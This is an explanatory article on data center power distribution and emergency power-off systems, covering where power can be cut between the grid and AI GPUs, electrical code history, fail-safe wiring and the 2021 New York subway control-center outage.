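# Physical emergency shutdown in data centers: power-off buttons, cable cutters and cutting power to AI hardware

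## How electricity reaches an AI server and where it can be interrupted

A physical emergency shutdown cuts the electricity to a data center's computers, so it doesn't rely on the software to stop itself. Operators normally do this with circuit breakers, which are switches that can safely interrupt a large current and close again. Some computer rooms also have an emergency power-off (EPO) control, usually a guarded red button, that disconnects all the equipment in a room or zone from its power sources. Engineers in other industries also cut the conductor itself with a blade or a small explosive charge. No data center operator appears to have publicly documented a blade-based power cutter in a working facility.

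Developers train and run the largest AI models on tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. Somebody can, in principle, switch off the electricity to the buildings that house these chips, but whether the computers stop depends heavily on which switch is used. Builders install batteries, generators and duplicate cables to keep the computers running when a supply is lost, and this equipment works the same way whether a storm or a person cut the supply.

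Cutting the power stops the hardware at once only if the cut is downstream of the last energy store, or if somebody also disconnects the stores. "Downstream" means toward the chip and "upstream" means toward the grid. An energy store can be a battery, a flywheel, a capacitor, or a diesel generator with fuel in its tank.

Engineers measure these supplies in kilowatts (kW, a thousand watts) and megawatts (MW, a thousand kilowatts). The average American home draws about 1.2 kW, while a cluster of 20,840 NVIDIA H100 GPUs needs about 26 MW, according to *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (2024), a study by Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball at the research firm SemiAnalysis. The grid delivers alternating current (AC), which swings back and forth 50 or 60 times a second. Chips and batteries use direct current (DC), which flows one way, so every data center converts AC to DC somewhere along the path.

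### From the grid to the data hall

Large campuses take power straight from high-voltage transmission lines. Ontiveros and colleagues give usual levels of 138, 230 or 345 kilovolts (kV), and AMD's *Data Center Design Guide* gives 230 to 500 kV for large facilities. The high voltage reduces losses by keeping the current down, because the power wasted in a conductor is proportional to the square of the current. Large sites use three-phase AC, in which power equals √3 × voltage × current. An 80 MVA transformer (a megavolt-ampere is roughly a megawatt) therefore carries about 200 amperes at 230 kV and about 1,400 at 33 kV.

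The campus substation typically has several transformers of 50 to 100 MVA each, which step the supply down to medium voltage, between 4 and 35 kV. Two 80 MVA transformers could supply a campus with a peak demand of 150 MW, but a cautious builder installs three that share the load. If an operator opens the breaker on one, the other two can still carry the full load. To disconnect the campus from the grid, the operator has to open the breakers on all three transformers or on the incoming lines.

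Medium-voltage feeders run from the substation to switchgear, metal cabinets that hold breakers, meters and protective relays. The feeders continue to a second set of transformers beside each data hall, the room that holds the server racks. These smaller transformers, usually rated at 2.5 or 3 MVA, reduce the voltage to 415 volts, or to 480 in NVIDIA's reference designs. A 3 MVA transformer can deliver about 4,200 amperes at 415 volts, so builders put it as close to the racks as they can.

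Builders divide a hall into pods, each with its own transformer, generator and switchboard. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that one Microsoft building has 48 MW of computing in five halls of four pods each, or 2.4 MW per pod. NVIDIA's GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws about 130 kW, so each pod could power 18 racks, or roughly 1,300 GPUs. The pod's main breaker would carry power for those 1,300 GPUs, a feeder supplying a whole hall for about 5,200, and the building's incoming supply for about 26,000.

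Opening any of these breakers would normally stop none of the GPUs, because the main stores all lie further down.

### Generators and batteries

The generator connects at the low-voltage switchboard through an automatic transfer switch, which moves the pod from the grid to the generator when grid power fails. Each generator delivers 2 to 3 MW and usually burns diesel. Opening any breaker between the grid and the transfer switch therefore starts the generator, which can run until its fuel runs out.

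A generator's engine needs about a minute to reach full output, so an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) powers the servers until then. Its rectifier turns AC into DC and keeps a bank of batteries charged, and its inverter turns DC back into AC for the servers. Ontiveros and colleagues put a UPS's typical response time below 10 milliseconds. Opening the breaker between the transfer switch and the UPS cuts off both the grid and the generator, but the servers keep running for minutes until the batteries run out.

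The UPS output breaker is the first cut point downstream of both of these large energy stores. Stopping the UPS's inverter alone could leave the servers powered, because a UPS also contains a static bypass, an electronic switch that connects the load directly to the incoming supply if the inverter fails. An emergency stop therefore has to either open the output breaker or block the bypass, the input and the battery together.

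Cooling usually branches off before the UPS, on its own path, so a cut at the UPS output can leave pumps and chillers running while the servers lose power. However, *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes distribution units after the UPS that feed both the racks and the cooling devices. An operator has to know which arrangement a hall uses before deciding where a shutdown button should act.

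### Why one open breaker may change nothing

Power enters the hall from the UPS through power distribution units (cabinets with a breaker for each circuit) or busways (solid metal bars that run above the racks). A tap-off box on the busway feeds each rack through a flexible cable called a whip. A 2N design duplicates everything from the UPS to the whip. Each rack draws power from both an A side and a B side, and either side can carry the full load alone. If someone opens the A breaker, the B side takes over and the training job continues.

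The largest operators consider full duplication wasteful and use leaner schemes, such as installing four independent systems where three would be enough. *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 NVIDIA white paper by Huntington and Tu, describes the same approach at the rack, which is fed by four 100-ampere, 480-volt whips (flexible power cables) and needs only three. If one breaker is open, the rack again keeps running. If two are open, the rack is short of power, and the outcome depends on whether the servers reduce their draw before the protection on the remaining whips trips.

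A "catcher" scheme keeps one spare UPS for several working ones. When a working unit drops out, a static transfer switch, which uses power electronics instead of moving contacts, shifts the load to the spare almost instantly. Opening the output of one working UPS upstream of the switch therefore doesn't cut power to the load, because the spare takes over.

An emergency stop for a room has to disconnect every feed to that room within a short interval, so its designer has to know about all of them. A single forgotten whip, the flexible cable that supplies a rack, can keep a few servers running. In shared-spare schemes, the designer must also include sources that normally carry no current.

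### Inside the rack

The whips end at power shelves, drawers of power supplies that convert 415 or 480 volts AC to about 48 or 54 volts DC. A vertical copper busbar carries the DC power to the server trays. At 54 volts, a rack drawing 130 kW needs about 2,400 amperes, and one drawing 250 kW needs about 4,600. The latest version of MGX, NVIDIA's open rack design, supports racks up to 250 kW with a 5,000-ampere liquid-cooled busbar, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories* (2026).

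Many racks have their own energy storage. In the open rack design that Meta introduced a decade before Ontiveros and colleagues' paper, the power shelves can include battery backup units that replace the central UPS and carry the load for a few minutes. These batteries are downstream of even the breaker in the tap-off box, so an EPO button that opens every AC breaker in the room leaves the servers running until the batteries drain, unless the EPO circuit also commands the batteries to disconnect.

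Capacitors store less energy than batteries. In a training run, thousands of GPUs compute and exchange data in step, and NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* reports that a rack's draw can jump between about 30 and 100 percent of its maximum within milliseconds. Capacitors in or near the rack absorb those swings. Huntington and Tu give 1,200 joules for each 18.3 kW power supply in a new design, enough for about 66 milliseconds at full output. That delay is too short to matter to someone who wants to stop a model. The batteries in the same design add a significant delay because they supply 80 kW for 60 seconds, or 4.8 million joules.

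Each server tray has one more switch, a hot-swap controller, which connects it to the busbar and lets a technician pull out one tray while the others stay on. Analog Devices' *Protection and Telemetry in AI with 800 V Hot Swap* shows the controller as the first component in the tray's power path, downstream of the rack's batteries and supercapacitors. Switching it off therefore cuts the tray off from all stored energy except the charge in the board's own capacitors. But each controller cuts power to only one tray, so a large cluster has thousands of them. It also interrupts the current with an electronically controlled transistor, which makes it less useful than a breaker to anyone who wants a physical cut because they distrust the control systems. After the controller, converters on the board lower the voltage to 12 volts and finally to the roughly one volt that the GPU uses.

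The table lists the cut points of a conventional AC site in order from the grid to the chip.

| Cut point | Typical voltage and rating | What loses this supply | Main stores still downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation breakers | 138–500 kV; transformers of 50–100 MVA | The campus, if all of them open | Generators, UPS batteries, rack batteries |
| Medium-voltage feeder breaker | 4–35 kV | A building, a hall or several pods | Generators, UPS batteries, rack batteries |
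| Pod main breaker, above the transfer switch | 415–480 V AC; 2.5–3 MVA | One pod | Generator, UPS batteries, rack batteries |
| UPS input breaker | 415–480 V AC | One side of a pod | UPS batteries, rack batteries |
| UPS output breaker | 415–480 V AC | One side of a pod | Rack batteries, where fitted |
| Distribution-unit or tap-off breaker | 415–480 V AC; often 100 A | One feed to one rack | Rack batteries, where fitted |
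| Hot-swap controller | 48–54 V DC | One server tray | Capacitors on the board |

Some AI sites have no backup power for their GPUs. A training job can resume from a saved copy of its state, so an outage costs its owner less than it would cost a bank, and some operators have decided that GPU backup is not worth the money. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a site in Atlanta, chosen for its reliable grid supply, where the GPU fleet has no on-site generators, UPS or duplicate feeds. At a site like that, opening a breaker far upstream could shut down an entire hall of GPUs almost immediately. In one guide, AMD recommends UPS protection only for the network switches, storage and control systems. Cutting power upstream of the UPS would then stop the GPUs while the machines that schedule their work stayed on. AMD also suggests putting supercapacitor shelves in the racks, which would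 keep the GPUs running slightly longer after a power cut.

### What 800-volt direct current changes

Low-voltage busbars are approaching a practical limit, which Analog Devices puts at perhaps 250 kW per rack. Huntington and Tu, however, plan for 570 kW at 54 volts with fully liquid-cooled shelves, which implies more than 10,000 amperes in one rack. They and Analog Devices expect racks of around a megawatt to need a higher voltage, and much of the industry has settled on 800 volts DC. At that voltage, a 250 kW rack needs about 310 amperes and a 1 MW rack needs 1,250.

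The change comes in stages, each of which moves the conversion from AC to DC, and often the batteries, to a different place. In the first stage, a separate power rack stands beside the compute racks, takes in ordinary AC through twelve or more whips and puts out up to 660 kW at 800 volts. NVIDIA scheduled it for production in the third quarter of 2026. The batteries move from the compute rack to the power rack, which makes it easier to cut power to the compute rack. The DC cables between the two racks are downstream of the batteries, so opening them removes every source of power except the capacitors. Each cable carries 125 amperes, or 100 kW, so a 250 kW rack has at least three, and all of them must be opened to cut its power. The cables also have an interlock that removes the voltage if the connection loosens.

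The next stage, due from the third quarter of 2027, puts the conversion at the end of a row. A power center of up to 2 MW feeds an 800-volt busway, and a tap-off box supplies each rack. Huntington and Tu include two electrical safety features that would also suit an emergency stop. One is a shunt trip, a coil inside a breaker that opens the breaker when energized by an outside signal. The other is a normally open contactor in the tap-off box, a switch that stays closed only while it receives an enabling signal from the rack connector. If that signal is lost, even because of a broken wire, the contactor opens and the rack loses power. A shunt trip does not work if its signal wire breaks, so the contactor is safer for a shutdown that has to work on the first attempt.

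The power supply is still redundant after the change of voltage. The same white paper describes a group of four power centers, each of about 1.6 MW, in which any three can power a 4.8 MW cluster, so switching off one would leave every GPU running.

For new buildings, NVIDIA plans 4.8 MW power blocks that take in medium voltage outdoors and send 800 volts DC into the hall, with one spare block for every four. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* describes a later version, dated to 2029, that would convert medium voltage directly with solid-state transformers and remove several cabinets between the grid and the rack. There would then be fewer places to cut power, and each cut would shut off more equipment. StorageReview also reports that in the hybrid sites, network switches, storage, cooling and management systems stay on AC, so cutting the DC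 supply there would stop the GPUs but leave those systems running.

Direct current is harder to interrupt than alternating current because it never passes through zero, so the arc between the opening contacts does not weaken by itself. Huntington and Tu say that a conventional breaker on an 800-volt branch may take up to 20 milliseconds to clear a fault, while a solid-state breaker may take less than one. This difference matters for protecting people and equipment from a short circuit, but hardly matters for stopping a training run.

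AC remains the default. Network World's *Google, Microsoft and Nvidia back 800V DC standard for AI data centers* reports that Amazon Web Services has not committed to 800 volts. Google has also worked with Meta and Microsoft on a variant that uses plus and minus 400 volts, according to Converge Digest's *Google Pushes 1 MW AI Rack Power Architecture and Liquid Cooling Blueprint*. An operator with halls of different generations on one campus may therefore need a different shutdown circuit for each generation.

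Batteries are the larger complication, because they can keep the busway live after the AC input is opened. NVIDIA says an advantage of 800-volt distribution is that builders can put storage wherever it works best, from capacitors beside the racks to large battery systems at the grid connection. The designs for new halls also allow batteries on the DC side of the power block. A shutdown circuit for a hall with batteries there has to either trip the converters and every battery on the bus, or open the tap-off boxes downstream of them all.

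## Emergency power-off systems: circuits, codes and reasons for installing them

An EPO button is a small switch on a low-voltage circuit that opens breakers, which may be in other rooms. None of the current it stops passes through the button. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA, 2024), which publishes the US electrical code, calls this kind of device and circuit a "remote disconnect control" and the breaker they operate a "disconnecting means". The 2026 code makes the same distinction for a building's main disconnect. According to Electrical Contractor's *Modernizing the Code's Structure*, a remote control may operate the main disconnect but doesn't count as one.

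### What one press of the button does

Suppose somebody presses the button in a conventional AC hall with an A feed and a B feed, each with its own UPS. The button latches, so its contact stays switched after the person lets go. The contact operates a control relay, a switch that an electromagnet moves. One small contact can't drive dozens of breakers, so the relay signals them all at once. Designers often give this control circuit its own battery, because the mains may already have failed when somebody needs the button.

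In a common arrangement, the relay then applies a voltage to the shunt trip coil in each breaker. The coil moves a plunger that releases a latch, and a spring forces the contacts apart. This takes tens of milliseconds. Because the coil only has to release the spring, a weak signal can open a breaker that carries thousands of amperes. If the relay trips the breakers on every feed to the room, the ordinary AC supply is now off.

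Shutting off a UPS takes more than one step, because it can supply power from its batteries or through its static bypass. Schneider Electric's *Symmetra PX 250/500*, a support note for one large UPS, lists what the EPO signal does. It trips the output breaker and the battery breakers, turns off the inverter modules, and turns off the unit if it is running on static bypass. Together these steps cut every power path through the UPS to the servers.

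Other models in the same family behave differently. According to Schneider Electric, the signal on the 100 kW version trips only the battery breakers, and the customer has to add a shunt trip to an upstream breaker to remove the input power. Without that optional part, pressing the button disconnects the batteries but leaves the UPS connected to the grid. On the 20, 40 and 80 kW versions, the signal does disconnect the output, but the UPS doesn't record the event in its log, so an engineer investigating the outage won't find the cause there.

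Despite its name, Schneider Electric's remote power-off accessory doesn't provide full EPO protection by itself, according to the company's *RPO (Remote Power-Off) device must be integrated with a valid EPO Device*. The installer has to connect it to a system that also removes utility power from the UPS. According to Schneider Electric's *What is EPO in Smart-UPS SRT?*, one smaller UPS model shuts off without going to battery when it receives an EPO signal, and somebody has to restart it by hand.

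Schneider Electric gives opposite instructions for wiring an EPO switch to several UPSs, depending on the installation. For most of its Smart-UPS range, it requires a separate pair of wires from the switch to each unit, and warns that chaining the units together causes erratic behavior and unexpected loss of output. To turn off all the UPSs at the same moment in another installation, it says to use only the remote signal, connected in series through every unit. An electrician who wires one product the way another requires could build a circuit that trips without cause or leaves a UPS running.

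Batteries in the racks and servers need their own connection to the EPO circuit. IBM's *Computer room emergency power off* describes a computer with an integrated battery backup, which keeps the computer running after the room loses power if it isn't connected to the room's EPO system. A cable from the room's EPO circuit to the computer's own EPO panel lets the EPO button disconnect the power cords and the internal battery together. The computer then loses all data in its volatile memory (memory that needs power to keep its contents).

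Finally, in rooms that follow the US rules, the button or a similar control beside it must cut power to the dedicated cooling and ventilation and close the fire and smoke dampers, which are flaps in the ducts. Otherwise, the fans would supply a fire with oxygen and spread its smoke. Servers don't need cooling once they lose power, but if the circuit misses a power feed, the servers on that feed will keep heating a room whose fans have stopped.

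### When a wire breaks

A designer has to choose whether the breakers open when a signal arrives or when it disappears. A shunt trip opens the breaker when a signal arrives, usually from a normally open button, which closes its contact when pressed. An undervoltage release is a coil that holds the breaker's latch in place while it has power. Its button is normally closed, so current flows until someone presses it. The contactor in NVIDIA's 800-volt design also opens when its signal disappears. Schneider's older Smart-UPS models accept only a normally open contact, and the newer ones can use either kind.

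These two circuits fail in opposite directions.

| Fault in the control circuit | Breakers open when a signal arrives | Breakers open when a signal disappears |
|---|---|---|
| A wire to the button breaks | The hall keeps running and the button no longer works | The hall loses power |
| The two wires to the button touch | The hall loses power | The hall keeps running and the button no longer works |
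| The control supply fails | The hall keeps running and the button no longer works | The hall loses power |

Engineers call the circuit in the last column fail-safe because it cuts the power when a wire breaks or a supply fails, the faults they usually worry about most. This protects firefighters, but it also means that a loose terminal can shut down a hall full of working computers, which is expensive for the owner. The other circuit avoids that outage, but the same fault can disable the button without changing how it looks, and people may discover that it is dead only when they press it during a fire.

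Supervision reduces the conflict. The installer puts a resistor across the contact at the far end of a normally open circuit, and the control panel sends a current through it that is far too small to trip anything. If a wire breaks, the current stops and the panel raises an alarm. Fire alarm systems have long used this method. But supervision covers only the wires that carry this current, and it can't show that a breaker's mechanism is free to move.

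The number of breakers also matters, because a single contact can trigger the shutdown but every breaker must open for it to succeed. If each of *n* breakers opens on command with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a complete shutdown is *pⁿ*. With 20 breakers and a 99 percent chance for each, that is about 82 percent. Raising each breaker to 99.9 percent brings the total to about 98 percent. These inputs are illustrative, but they show why a room with many feeds needs better breakers and more testing than a room with one, and why a backup cut further downstream can be worth its cost.

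### The 1959 fire and the reason for the button

The American rules go back to a 1959 fire at the Pentagon, according to TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* (2010). The fire started in a computer room that was run by an Air Force statistical agency and had no sprinklers. Magnetic tape fueled the fire for more than five hours, and it burned through 4,000 square feet and did $30 million of damage to the building and the computers. Congress then asked NFPA to write fire rules for computer rooms, including one for a switch to cut the power. Richard Schlosser, president of the design firm TiePoint Engineering, pieced together this history during a week in a library, while looking for arguments to change the rule.

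The losses that led to the rule were mostly machines, records and part of a building, but half a century later people defended the button mainly as a way to protect firefighters. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No*, which discusses the 2005 code, says the computer-room rules are mainly intended to protect firefighters from injury and electrocution, with the spread of smoke and fire as a further concern.

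The spread of backup power explains much of this. In an ordinary building, a fire crew can open the main breaker and then treat the wiring as dead, but in a data hall, batteries and generators can keep it live. Crews need to know whether equipment is live before they use a hose on it, and the Consulting-Specifying Engineer article points out that they have no time to study a wiring diagram. Lamendola's *National Electrical Code Top Ten Tips* gives the same reason for the special rules for computer rooms in the 2023 code.

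### Article 645: looser wiring in exchange for a button

The National Electrical Code (NEC) has legal force where a state or city adopts it. The local official who enforces it, often a fire marshal or building inspector, is called the "authority having jurisdiction". Chapters 1 to 4 cover electrical installations in general, and later chapters modify them for special places and equipment. Article 645 modifies them for rooms that house information technology equipment. A designer who follows only the general chapters doesn't have to install an EPO.

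The main benefit of following Article 645 is looser rules for cables under a raised floor. Many computer rooms have such a floor, and the space beneath it carries both cables and cold air. The code normally treats a space that carries air through a building as a plenum and restricts what may go in it, because burning cable insulation there could send toxic fumes to other rooms. It also normally requires installers to fasten cables in place. Data center staff move equipment constantly and would have to unfasten and refasten the cables each time.

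Article 645 relaxes both rules. Installers may leave the cables of listed computer equipment (equipment approved by a recognized testing body) unsecured, and may use some kinds of cable and conduit that the general rules prohibit in a plenum. In return, the owner isolates the room and provides a way to cut its power. EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*, by the electrical engineer Matthew Danowski, presents the EPO as a way to offset the extra fire risk from the relaxed wiring rules.

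NFPA's second draft of the 2026 edition sets six conditions for using the relaxed wiring rules:

- The room has disconnecting means that comply with section 645.10.
- It has its own cooling and ventilation, or shares a system whose dampers close when smoke detectors or the disconnecting means operate.
- All information technology and communications equipment in the room is listed.
- Only the people who maintain and operate the equipment occupy the room or have access to it.
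- Fire-resistant walls, floors and ceilings separate it from the rest of the building.
- The room contains only electrical equipment and wiring associated with its operation.

Section 645.10 requires an approved means of disconnecting all electronic equipment in the room or in a designated zone. It also requires a similar means of disconnecting the dedicated cooling and closing the dampers.

Older editions made it easy to miss that Article 645 is optional. Solar365's *645-Information Technology Equipment* reproduces wording under which the article "shall apply, provided all of the following conditions are met", which a reader could take as a description of computer rooms in general. The newer wording permits alternative wiring methods where the owner meets the conditions, so it is clearer that the relaxed wiring is offered in return for meeting them. Even so, in *Understanding the 2026 NEC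 Changes to Article 645*, a building official who writes as jar546 admits that he enforced the EPO requirement for years without checking whether a project used the relaxed wiring. Designers argued with him, but none pointed out that they had followed the general rules and could leave the button out. One anecdote from a web forum can't show how common the mistake is, but it suggests that some American data centers have EPO buttons that no rule required.

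Builders of some new data halls also have less reason to accept an emergency power-off button in exchange for relaxed rules on cables under a raised floor. If they run power along overhead busways and keep cables out of the air path, they gain little from those rules.

Owners who do want the relaxed wiring can still avoid the button if the room houses a "critical operations data system". Danowski gives the code's definition: a system that needs continuous operation for reasons of public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. The last of these could cover almost any commercial data center, though the local authority has to agree. The draft for 2026 keeps five conditions for this exception:

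- The owner maintains an approved procedure for removing power and stopping air movement in the room or zone.
- Qualified people are continuously available to advise emergency responders and show them how to disconnect the power.
- The room has smoke detection.
- It has a suitable fire suppression system.
- The cables under any raised floor comply with specified rules.

Under the exception, a site doesn't need the button, but trained staff must still be able to cut the power by following a written procedure. The same draft requires these critical systems to have selective coordination, meaning that a fault opens only the breaker nearest to it. An EPO disconnects everything, so it fits badly with the rest of such a design.

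The 2005 code offered a second way to avoid the power-off requirement, through Article 685 on integrated electrical systems. The article covers plants where a sudden loss of power would be dangerous and the equipment needs an orderly shutdown. Consulting-Specifying Engineer gives nuclear power plants and paper mills as examples. A room could fall under the article if only qualified people serviced the equipment and the local authority accepted the safeguards.

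A hall without an emergency power-off button may still have a circuit that cuts its power automatically. Danowski describes the 2013 edition of NFPA 75, a separate fire standard for computer equipment, which calls for cutting the power when a gas suppression system floods the room. The owner can keep the power on if a documented risk analysis shows that the equipment needs it. Any ventilation that would blow the gas out of the room also has to stop. Danowski also covers NFPA 90A and the International Mechanical Code, which require smoke detectors to stop air handlers above a certain size. The mechanical code exempts systems that can't spread smoke beyond the room where it starts, which covers most units that only recirculate a hall's air. Finding out what can shut down a particular hall therefore requires checking its fire panel as well as looking for buttons.

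### The 2011 change and the 2026 edition

Until 2011 the code required EPO controls at the principal exit doors, where firefighters could find them but visitors could mistake them for the button that opens the door. In 2007 members of AFCOM, an association of data center managers, and the Uptime Institute, which advises operators on reliability, began a campaign to change the rule. Large companies had already lobbied NFPA without success. The new group traveled around the country to persuade code panel members and the fire services, and its proposal got through the final opportunity for objections in June 2010.

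Under the 2011 code, an owner may agree on another location for the switch with the local authority. Schlosser's example was a locked room, like an elevator closet, that firefighters can enter but the public can't. Alternatively, the owner can keep a trained supervisor on duty at all hours to meet the fire crew and take them through an approved procedure before they go in. The fire services accepted the change reluctantly. Schlosser recalled that many saw it as a big step backwards for safety, after the code had led them for decades to expect a switch at the door.

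TechTarget expected local adoption to take one to three years. Buildings constructed under older editions of the code may still have their buttons at the exits, so a button's location reflects the building's age as much as its owner's view of risk.

The 2026 edition leaves the exchange as it was, judging by NFPA's second draft. The conditions for relaxed wiring move from section 645.4 to 645.5, and their cross-references now point to a new article on low-energy cables. The panel says it edited the sections on special wiring and critical systems to correct section references. The official on the building code forum reads the draft the same way and warns colleagues not to think the EPO rule has become stricter. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Summary of Significant 2026 NEC Changes* (2025) goes from Article 625 to Article 680 with no entry for Article 645, which fits that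 reading.

The third condition now also allows measurement, control and laboratory equipment in the room. NFPA's *Working Draft of NEC Code-Making Panel 12 Meeting Output* (2024) gives the needs of quantum computers as the reason. A change elsewhere in the 2026 code may help fire crews more. According to Minnesota's summary, a plaque or directory must show where to disconnect every energy source that isn't located at the main service disconnect, which could save crews a long search at a campus with generators and batteries in several places.

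### International rules and TIA-942

IEC 60364, the international standard for electrical installations in buildings, which European countries use as the basis for their national rules, calls for emergency switching wherever somebody may need to cut the supply to remove an unexpected danger. The designer has to decide whether a given computer room is such a place, and the choice of cables under the floor does not affect that decision.

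If a designer installs emergency switching, international rules require that one action by one person be enough to operate it. The switch should act as directly as possible on the supply conductors. Breakers under remote control should open when their coils lose power, so that a broken control wire cuts the power instead of disabling the emergency switch when someone is in danger. Any other technique must be equally safe when it fails. The control must also stay in the off position, and releasing it must not restore the power. Otherwise, somebody who pulled the button back out could re-energize equipment that a colleague was touching.

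The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes an emergency stop from emergency switching off. An emergency stop halts a dangerous movement and may keep the power on briefly to brake the machine. Emergency switching off cuts the power because the electricity itself is the danger. A computer-room EPO is closer to emergency switching off, since it gives the machines no time to shut down properly.

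The first edition (2005) of TIA-942, a data center standard from the US Telecommunications Industry Association that builders also use abroad, left the decision to Article 645. Its advisory annex recommended a covered EPO station at each exit, with a telephone and a list of emergency contacts beside it. It also suggested a bypass for maintenance and an abort switch to stop an accidental shutdown. The advice on exits reflects the code of that time, which gave owners no say in the location until 2011.

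### Should a data center have one?

The first reason to install an EPO is to help people who are already in danger. MTE's *Emergency Power Off* (2022), an application note from an equipment maker, lists equipment that is burning or smoking, a person receiving an electric shock, and a person who has accidentally touched dangerous equipment. In each case, somebody needs the power off within seconds and may not know which breaker feeds the equipment. A five-minute control room procedure is too slow to help a technician who can't let go of a live conductor.

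This argument is stronger when there are many power sources, because a person working by hand would have to find and open every relevant breaker. With an EPO circuit, the designers work out which breakers must open in advance, with the drawings in front of them and nobody in danger.

Schneider Electric's White Paper 22, *Understanding EPO and its Downtime Risks* (2015), defines an EPO as a control that can power down a device or a whole installation from a single point. Operators object to that single point of control because they spend heavily to prevent any single fault from stopping the servers. Consulting-Specifying Engineer mentions untrained staff disconnecting a room by mistake and boxes stacked against the button. Ken Brill, founder of the Uptime Institute, called an unplanned EPO trip "a corporate heart attack". Sabotage is also a worry, since a saboteur needs no knowledge of the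 electrical system to use the button.

Operators who leave out the button argue that early smoke detection, fire suppression, trained staff and a good procedure protect people about as well, without the daily risk of an accidental outage. This argument is persuasive for a hall where qualified people are present at all hours and the public never enters. It is much weaker for a site with few staff at night, because the alternative depends on having someone there who knows the building when the fire crew arrives. The US code's exception for critical systems accordingly requires qualified people to be continuously available.

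Operators record every accidental shutdown because customers notice, but nobody can easily count the injuries that an emergency power-off (EPO) button prevented. Comparisons based on outage reports therefore make EPO systems look worse than they are. Fire services have the opposite bias, because they face the danger of live equipment and bear none of the cost of downtime.

Owners can often compromise by installing local breakers or disconnects near the equipment and keeping the control for the whole hall in a locked room for the fire crew. Technicians can then cut power to one rack or row during an electrical accident, so they are less likely to need the hall-wide button and the owner has less reason to fear it. If an owner omits the hall-wide control, no single action can shut down the hall for any purpose, including stopping an AI system.

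### Covers, keys, zones and tests

Most operators who keep an EPO guard the button against accidental presses. The simplest guard is a hinged clear cover, which keeps an elbow or a box from hitting the button and adds about a second to a deliberate press. Some covers sound an alarm when lifted, which gives a person who mistook the button for a door release a chance to reconsider. A clear label also helps, as does a door release of a different color some distance away. Since 2011 the US code has expressly allowed additional means of preventing unintentional operation.

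A key switch keeps more people from using the control, which may include those who need it. If the key is in a manager's desk, the fire crew can't use the control, so the owner has to place a key where responders will find it and tell them about it. Two-step activation avoids the key by having the user, for example, press two buttons together or turn a knob before pushing it. However, IEC 60364's preference for a single action makes some of these schemes hard to justify where the hazard is electric shock.

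A short delay with an abort switch lets staff cancel a mistaken press. It also keeps the equipment live for those extra seconds, which is a serious danger to anyone receiving a shock, though it matters little in a smoky room. The designer also has to decide whether the power goes off or stays on if the timer fails.

Zoning limits the damage from a mistake that gets past the other safeguards. The designer divides a hall into areas with separate EPO circuits, so a wrong press stops perhaps one pod of four. The US code requires each such zone to have an approved way of confining fire and smoke, because a crew that cuts power to one zone needs the fire to stay there. The electrical boundaries have to match the physical ones. A rack in one zone that draws its B feed from another would keep running after someone presses the button for its own zone. A spare UPS that can serve several zones needs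 an output that each zone's circuit can cut off separately. More zones also mean more buttons, and a firefighter has to choose the right one.

A complete test of an emergency power-off system cuts all power to the hall, so the best time to do one is before the hall enters service. The builders can then connect test loads, press each button and confirm that every source goes off. They can repeat the test with the grid disconnected and the generators running, and again on static bypass, because the circuit has to work in all of these states. Later changes can make the results out of date, since the original circuit may not cut off a new rack with its own battery or an extra feed from another panel.

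In a working data hall, engineers can disconnect the trip outputs and check that a voltage reaches each one when somebody presses the button. This tests the contact, the relay and the wiring, but not the breakers. If the A and B sides can each carry the whole load, engineers can then trip the breakers on one side while the other feeds the servers, restore the first side, and repeat the test on the second. This trips every breaker without an outage, but doesn't test whether one press shuts off both sides together.

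A bypass keeps the button from tripping the breakers during this work, but the bypass also needs to be tested. Trinity Information Services, a healthcare computing company in Michigan, had permission from its fire authority to leave its EPO system in bypass. However, the building's drawings contained a mistake, and a loop in the wiring led around the bypass. Tom Roberts, who managed the facility, told TechTarget that he learned of the loop only after the EPO had shut down his data center again.

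## What accidental and missing power cut-offs have caused

A power cut-off can fail because somebody cuts power that should have stayed on, or because nobody can cut it when they need to. Both happened in 2021. In New York, somebody pressed an emergency power-off (EPO) button and about half the subway stopped. In Strasbourg, firefighters couldn't safely use large amounts of water on a burning data center because the power was still on.

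### The New York subway control center

New York City Transit directs its trains from the Rail Control Center. At 8:25 p.m. on August 29, 2021, the center's power supply from Con Edison dipped, and several pieces of mechanical equipment there stopped soon afterwards. The dip lasted only milliseconds and couldn't by itself explain the subway's failure, according to Bloomberg's *NYC Subway Failed Because Someone Pushed the Wrong Button*. At 9:06 p.m., somebody pressed the emergency power-off (EPO) button on one of the center's power distribution units, cutting power to all the equipment on that unit.

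Janno Lieber, then acting chair of the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), told CBS News that the backup batteries had started as intended. But a power distribution unit is normally downstream of the batteries, so its power-off button cuts equipment off from both the grid and the batteries.

Staff reset the unit's breakers at 10:30 p.m., 84 minutes after the button press, and had every system back to normal by 11:15, according to Mass Transit's *MTA's Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error*. The outage stranded more than 600 people on 80 trains, Newsday reported, and many of them climbed out and walked along the tracks. Service took longer to return because emergency crews had to search the tunnels for them. The whole shutdown lasted five hours, according to Bloomberg.

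New York State hired the engineering firms HDR and WSP to investigate. *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)* (Donelan, 2021), a post to a mailing list for network engineers, quotes WSP's main findings. WSP concluded from equipment logs and the manufacturer's assessment that somebody had most likely pressed the button. The investigators suspected an accident because the button's protective cover was missing, which is weaker evidence than they had that somebody pressed it.

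A cover might have prevented the outage, but other failures prolonged it. WSP said staff took unacceptably long to restore power. HDR blamed how the center organized its maintenance and the lack of a proper system for monitoring power distribution. The dip 41 minutes earlier may also have misled staff by giving them a plausible but wrong explanation for the loss of power.

The MTA said it would add cables, so that equipment could draw power from another circuit, and install a system that shows the state of the building's electrical equipment. The governor ordered a review of every other control center. The extra circuits make a second accidental press less damaging, but pressing one unit's button may no longer make its equipment safe to touch.

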